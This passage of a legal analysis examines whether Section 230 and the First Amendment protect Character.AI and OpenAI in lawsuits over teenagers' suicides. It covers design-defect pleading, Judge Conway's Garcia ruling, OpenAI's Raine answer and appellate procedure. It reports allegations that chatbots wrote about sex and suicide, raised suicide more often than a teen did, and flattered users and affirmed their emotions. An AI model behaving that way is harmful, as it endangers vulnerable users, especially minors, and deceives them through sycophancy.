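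Goldman also thinks Kuhl misread *Lemmon*, because the Speed Filter was a tool for making content, whereas infinite scroll and autoplay are ways of consuming what others have made.

Bergman replied that the algorithms "don't care what they show the kids." He told Markey that they could show "moon beams and rainbows" as long as the child became addicted. Kuhl answered on legal grounds. Other people's posts may be a necessary cause of the harm, since nobody would scroll through an empty feed, but courts have repeatedly refused to apply Section 230 for that reason alone and instead ask what duty the company broke.

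I̶t seems to depend on the case.

The reply is convincing for notifications that wake a child at night, because their content hardly matters. It is less convincing for some of the firm's own cases, in which harmless videos would not have had the same effect. Bergman's testimony describes a nine-year-old who died attempting a "blackout challenge" from TikTok and a 16-year-old whose feed filled with videos promoting suicide.

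### What changed with chatbots

Goldman's objection is much weaker when the theory is applied to chatbots. People using ChatGPT talk to the chatbot rather than to other users, so there are no third-party posts to blame for the addiction. A chatbot is also more like the Speed Filter than like a feed, because it produces content. Character.AI is a partial exception because it has user-made Characters.

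In the social media cases, the plaintiffs had to separate the company's conduct from other people's posts, so their cases depended almost entirely on the second part of the *Barnes* test. In a chatbot case, plaintiffs can also rely on the third part by arguing that the company's model wrote the harmful text. The table sorts five common allegations by the parts of the test they avoid. None avoids the first part, which both companies probably meet.

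| Allegation | Does it treat the company as a publisher? | Does it rely on someone else's information? |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not check users' ages | No. The duty concerns who may use the app. | No. The company designed its own sign-up process. |
| The chatbot had human mannerisms | Probably not, although the mannerisms consist largely of words. | Mostly not, unless a user's description of a Character supplied them. |
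| Users had no tool for reporting problems | Not if the duty is only to provide the tool. | Probably not, if the model wrote the text that a user would report. |
| OpenAI released GPT-4o too early | No. The duty concerns testing before a product goes on sale. | No. OpenAI chose the release date. |
| The messages themselves were harmful | Probably yes. | Probably not, and the claim depends on this. |

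The early-release allegation has the least to do with publishing, since OpenAI made that decision before anyone's conversations on GPT-4o began. The age-check allegation is stronger against a chatbot company than against a social network. In *Doe II v. MySpace* (2009), a California appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims by girls who had met their attackers on the site. The girls wanted MySpace to keep predators away from minors, and the court saw this as a demand to control communications between users. A parent who says that Character.AI should have kept out a 14-year-old is not asking the company to control anyone else's messages.

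The reporting tool is a less certain case. A report button is a design feature, but it does little good unless the company acts on the reports. If the plaintiff's real complaint is that the company failed to remove something, the claim begins to resemble Zeran's against AOL, and the plaintiff would then need to show that the company's model wrote the text.

Human mannerisms are difficult to plead as a design defect for a different reason. A company makes a design decision when it has its chatbot say it has feelings, but users encounter that decision as sentences. A defendant can therefore argue that the lawsuit is really about what the chatbot wrote.

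### A second answer, and other uses

A plaintiff only has to defeat one part of the Section 230 test. If a court held that a chatbot's output was third-party content, the claim over the messages would probably fail, but the claims over age checks and early release could still survive because they concern duties unrelated to publishing. This is the main advantage of pleading design in a chatbot case, even for lawyers who are confident that the output is the company's own content.

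A court might still reject the second answer, because the messages would connect the missing age check to the child's death. A judge who followed *M.P.* might find the age check and the messages inextricably intertwined, while one who followed *Lemmon* would look at the duty the company allegedly breached and probably let the claim proceed.

Design claims also help plaintiffs answer a First Amendment defense, which companies can raise in addition to Section 230. Bergman argues that the First Amendment protects speech but not conduct, and that companies can make their products safer without removing any lawful content. In his written testimony, he goes further and says that chatbots "are not speech." He was more cautious when senators questioned him, saying that whether AI counts as speech is "sometimes yes sometimes no."

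The defective design theory is harder to apply to chatbots. Kuhl compared a platform's features to the paper in a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, as opposed to the sonnets themselves. A chatbot company has built something that writes the text, so the product's design is harder to separate from its content. Age checks and safety testing are still design, but an affectionate writing style may not be.

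Defective design also suits ordinary injury law, since a family does not have to show that any single message was unlawful. But a judge may decide that a chatbot is not a product. Kuhl's point about personalized experiences applies at least as well to ChatGPT, which writes a new reply for each user. Because of this risk, the families have good reason to plead negligence alongside strict liability, as they have done.

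### What the firm has said about its reasons

Bergman has said that he chose design claims for the firm's social media suits because they might survive Section 230. After mentioning the firm's suits against Character.AI and OpenAI, he told the Senate committee that "this is basically a design flaw" and that companies need to think about safety in advance. He did not say that the firm had framed those suits to avoid Section 230.

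Section 230 probably played some part, because the same lawyers had spent more than two years fighting over it before they filed Garcia's suit. Bergman's background may also explain the choice, since he was a product-liability lawyer long before he sued a technology company and believes that liability makes products safer. SMVLC does not represent the Raines, but their lawyers also pleaded strict product liability against OpenAI, so the approach does not depend on one firm's history with Section 230.

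## Did Character.AI and OpenAI rely on Section 230, and what have courts decided?

OpenAI invoked Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' suit. When Character Technologies asked a judge to dismiss *Garcia*, it argued mainly from the First Amendment and did not rely on Section 230. Judges in these cases have ruled on several other questions, but not on whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot writes.

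### The motions in *Garcia*

The defendants moved to dismiss on January 24, 2025, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Character Technologies called its chatbots novel but said that "the principles requiring dismissal are long settled." Google said it had played no part in Sewell Setzer's death.

Clay Calvert's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025) examines Character Technologies' motion. The company mainly argued that courts have consistently used the First Amendment to dismiss suits blaming media and technology companies for harmful speech, even where the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that its users have a right to receive what the Characters write, and that if Garcia won an order changing how the Characters talk, the order would violate that right. Finally, it argued that product-liability law does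 not apply to services or intangible ideas.

Calvert does not list Section 230 among the arguments, and Tech Edition's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide* reported that the motion did not explicitly cite it. Leaving it out did not forfeit the defense, because a defendant in federal court can still raise an affirmative defense in its answer.

### What Judge Conway decided

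In an order signed on May 20, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed, including those against Google.

On the First Amendment she agreed with the company on one point. It could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But that right only helps if the chatbot's output is speech. The company had compared talking to a Character with talking to a character in a video game, and the First Amendment protects video games. Conway replied that the Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas, and that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of software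 that runs a chatbot.)

Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett reasoned that when a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out the platform's own expressive choice. She was less sure about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine which posts those are, because no human may have chosen to exclude any particular view. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of that AI tool, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage."

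So she declined to end the suit on free speech grounds before anyone had produced evidence, but she did not rule that the output isn't speech. Eric Goldman, the law professor who had criticized Judge Kuhl's social media rulings, found even this indefensible. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he wrote that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the only sensible question for the judge was who was speaking. Even if she had agreed that the output was speech, the company might still have lost. In *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that speech does not automatically get constitutional protection, and noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

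Conway then had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, since Florida's strict liability applies only to products. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words or images as products, but they distinguish a container from the ideas inside it. Conway cited a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim came from a defect in the app rather than from anything expressed in it.

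Some of Garcia's allegations concerned what the Characters wrote about sex and suicide. Others concerned missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, Characters programmed with human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She accepted that the conversations may have been what finally harmed Sewell, but said the alleged defects had made them possible.

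That reasoning helps the families a lot, because they can use the conversations to prove the harm while blaming the design for it. Goldman calls this distinction between design and conversation "illusory," since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His criticism is reasonable for the chatbots' human mannerisms but much weaker for age checks, because a judge can see whether an app asks for proof of age without reading any conversations.

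### Did she reject Section 230 immunity?

Conway never mentions Section 230 in her 49-page ruling, and she describes the defendants' primary arguments as the two about speech and products. Some later reports mistakenly say that she rejected a claim of Section 230 immunity.

Conway was deciding what counts as a product under Florida law, which is a separate question from whether Section 230 applies. Her ruling is easy to mistake for a Section 230 decision because her distinction between an app's defects and the ideas within it resembles the one the Ninth Circuit drew in *Lemmon*, which was a Section 230 case. A court could agree with her about the product and still find that Section 230 barred part of the suit.

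Conway's remarks on speech also leave open whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. The statute applies to "information," and text can be information whether or not the First Amendment protects it. Immunity depends on who provided the information, and Conway did not decide that.

Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle the family suits, which ended *Garcia* before a final ruling. The judge's order is a trial court decision about a complaint, so other judges may follow it but don't have to.

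Kentucky sued Character Technologies in the same month. The Kentucky Attorney General said the app had more than 20 million monthly active users and that the company designed its Characters to entice children. The complaint also says that both the company and its users generate the Characters, which the company could cite if it argued that some of the content came from third parties.

### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

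In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI argued that Section 230 bars the family's claims, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company also said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release and that the complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

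Public attention went mostly to another defense, that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes a statement by the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who called OpenAI's response "disturbing." He said the company was trying "to find fault in everyone else," including Adam, who had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." Edelson was answering the misuse argument, but his last point also bears on Section 230, because if ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI programmed it to, it is harder to say that someone else was wholly responsible for what it wrote.

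OpenAI's defenses partly conflict. It defends its own work on the model by saying that it tested GPT-4o carefully, but to use Section 230 it has to show that the information came from someone else. It can still raise both defenses, because defendants can plead in the alternative. The misuse argument might even support the Section 230 defense, if OpenAI could show that Adam's prompts supplied whatever was harmful in the answers. By the family's count, however, ChatGPT mentioned suicide more often than Adam did, which weakens that argument.

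The law firm Houston Harbaugh had called Section 230 the "predictable defense" in *Raine* and suggested that the case could be the first to require a court to decide whether the statute covers algorithmic "authorship." Listing the defense in an answer does not force that decision, because the judge does not rule on it until one side asks. Defendants normally have to put affirmative defenses in the answer or risk losing them, so lawyers tend to list any they might want later. OpenAI did not seek an early ruling on Section 230 by filing a demurrer, California's equivalent of a motion to dismiss.

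If neither side asks for a ruling earlier, the issue may wait until summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the evidence leaves anything for a jury, or until trial. By then the judge would know much more about how the model produced the messages. The parties might also settle first, as they did in *Garcia*.

### Why would a company hold the defense back?

Neither company has given its reasons, so what follows is inference, though commentators have supplied part of it.

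Goldman noticed that the defendants in *Garcia* relied on their users' right to receive speech instead of claiming a right to publish it. He thought this let them avoid saying whether they were publishing the output, and still argue that they are not publishers if sued for defamation. Calvert similarly argued that focusing on the listener lets the court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking. Neither connects this to Section 230, but it is relevant because a company that claims a chatbot's messages as its own protected expression comes close to admitting that it provided them.

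The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already used this kind of argument against a social media company in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). It reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression under *Moody*, they were not information from someone else, so Section 230 did not protect them. That reasoning is a greater risk for a chatbot company than it was for TikTok, because TikTok was recommending videos that other people had made.

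Unlike Section 230, a First Amendment defense is also available to a company that wrote the words itself, because authors have free speech rights. If Character Technologies had fully won its First Amendment argument, who wrote the chatbot's output might never have mattered.

A company may also win without either defense. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money, and Walters sued for defamation in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on ordinary defamation law, without relying on Section 230. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and what the journalist already knew. She also found that Walters had not shown the necessary fault or any damages.

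A loss on Section 230 would probably hurt a company in other cases too, because plaintiffs everywhere would cite the ruling. Until a court rules, uncertainty about the statute helps the company somewhat in settlement talks. This may partly explain why a company would keep Section 230 in its answer without pressing it, though OpenAI may equally be waiting for a better moment.

### The coordinated California cases

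When the Section 230 question comes up, one judge will probably decide it for much of the California litigation against OpenAI. SMVLC and Tech Justice Law Project asked the courts to coordinate their seven suits with *Raine*. They expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in all eight, and warned that separate judges might rule inconsistently. They based the request on the suits' shared allegations about design, including a memory that stored intimate details about users and a tendency to flatter them and affirm their emotions.

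OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later suit, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on February 3, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), when the group had grown to twelve cases. He recommended San Francisco as the site. Tech Justice Law expected its October 2026 suits to join this coordinated proceeding, numbered JCCP 5431.

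Murphy also stayed the cases until a judge was assigned to manage them. During the stay, the parties could not file discovery motions or proceed with "pleading challenges," which include demurrers, so any demurrer based on Section 230 would have had to wait. Murphy did not discuss the merits of the defense.

Because the cases are coordinated, a single ruling on Section 230 could affect every family in the group, and one state appeals court, the First Appellate District, would review it. The plaintiffs had pointed out that there was very little appellate authority on harm from chatbots.

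OpenAI also faces suits outside this proceeding, including *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which is in federal court, and a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which it moved to dismiss in September 2026. Murphy's stay applies to neither, so if OpenAI relies on Section 230 in one of them, the judge in that case could rule on it first.

### A defense to liability, not an immunity from suit

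On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit made it harder for a company to appeal when it raises Section 230 early and loses. Meta and TikTok had appealed immediately after Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss several claims against them in the federal social media litigation.

Normally they could not have appealed so early, because a defendant who loses a ruling in federal court usually has to wait for the final judgment. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by a free speech group, notes that Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal Conway's order at once. The collateral order doctrine makes an exception for a few rulings that would be pointless to review later. The usual example is a ruling on a government official's immunity from suit. If the law protects someone from going through a trial, an appeal after the trial comes too late. Meta argued that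 Section 230 gives it this kind of protection.

Writing for a three-judge panel in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Nguyen (2026) rejected the argument. Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit," she wrote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. A defense to liability protects a company from having to pay, and an appeals court can still provide that protection after a trial by reversing the judgment. The panel therefore had no jurisdiction and dismissed the appeals without deciding whether Section 230 barred any of the claims.

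Meta had some support in the statute, which provides both that "no cause of action may be brought" and that "no liability may be imposed" under an inconsistent state law. The first phrase sounds like protection from being sued. Nguyen answered that the better reading of a statute sometimes leaves a little redundancy. Ninth Circuit judges had also called Section 230 an "immunity from suit" in past opinions, including *Lemmon*. Nguyen conceded that they had used "immunity" somewhat loosely, but said this wasn't binding because the court had never had to decide whether such rulings could be appealed early.

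Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) treats that as a convenient way to brush aside years of precedent. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that services of every size will now find it harder to get suits over user speech dismissed early. That is true where the trial judge gets Section 230 wrong, but a judge can still dismiss a suit at the start. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, described the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) as a blow to the technology companies, even though the judges did not rule on the merits.

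The decision applies to chatbot companies as much as to Meta, at least in the federal courts of California and the other western states in the Ninth Circuit. If OpenAI moved to dismiss a suit there under Section 230 and lost, it would ordinarily have to hand over evidence and perhaps face a jury before an appeals court considered whether the statute covers ChatGPT's output. An early motion is still worth making if the company expects to win, but losing one no longer brings an automatic right to an immediate appeal.

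The coordinated cases against OpenAI are in state court, where the Ninth Circuit's rule about appeals does not apply, but California has a similar rule. A defendant that loses a demurrer cannot appeal immediately as of right. It can ask the appeals court to step in early by issuing a writ, but the court may refuse.
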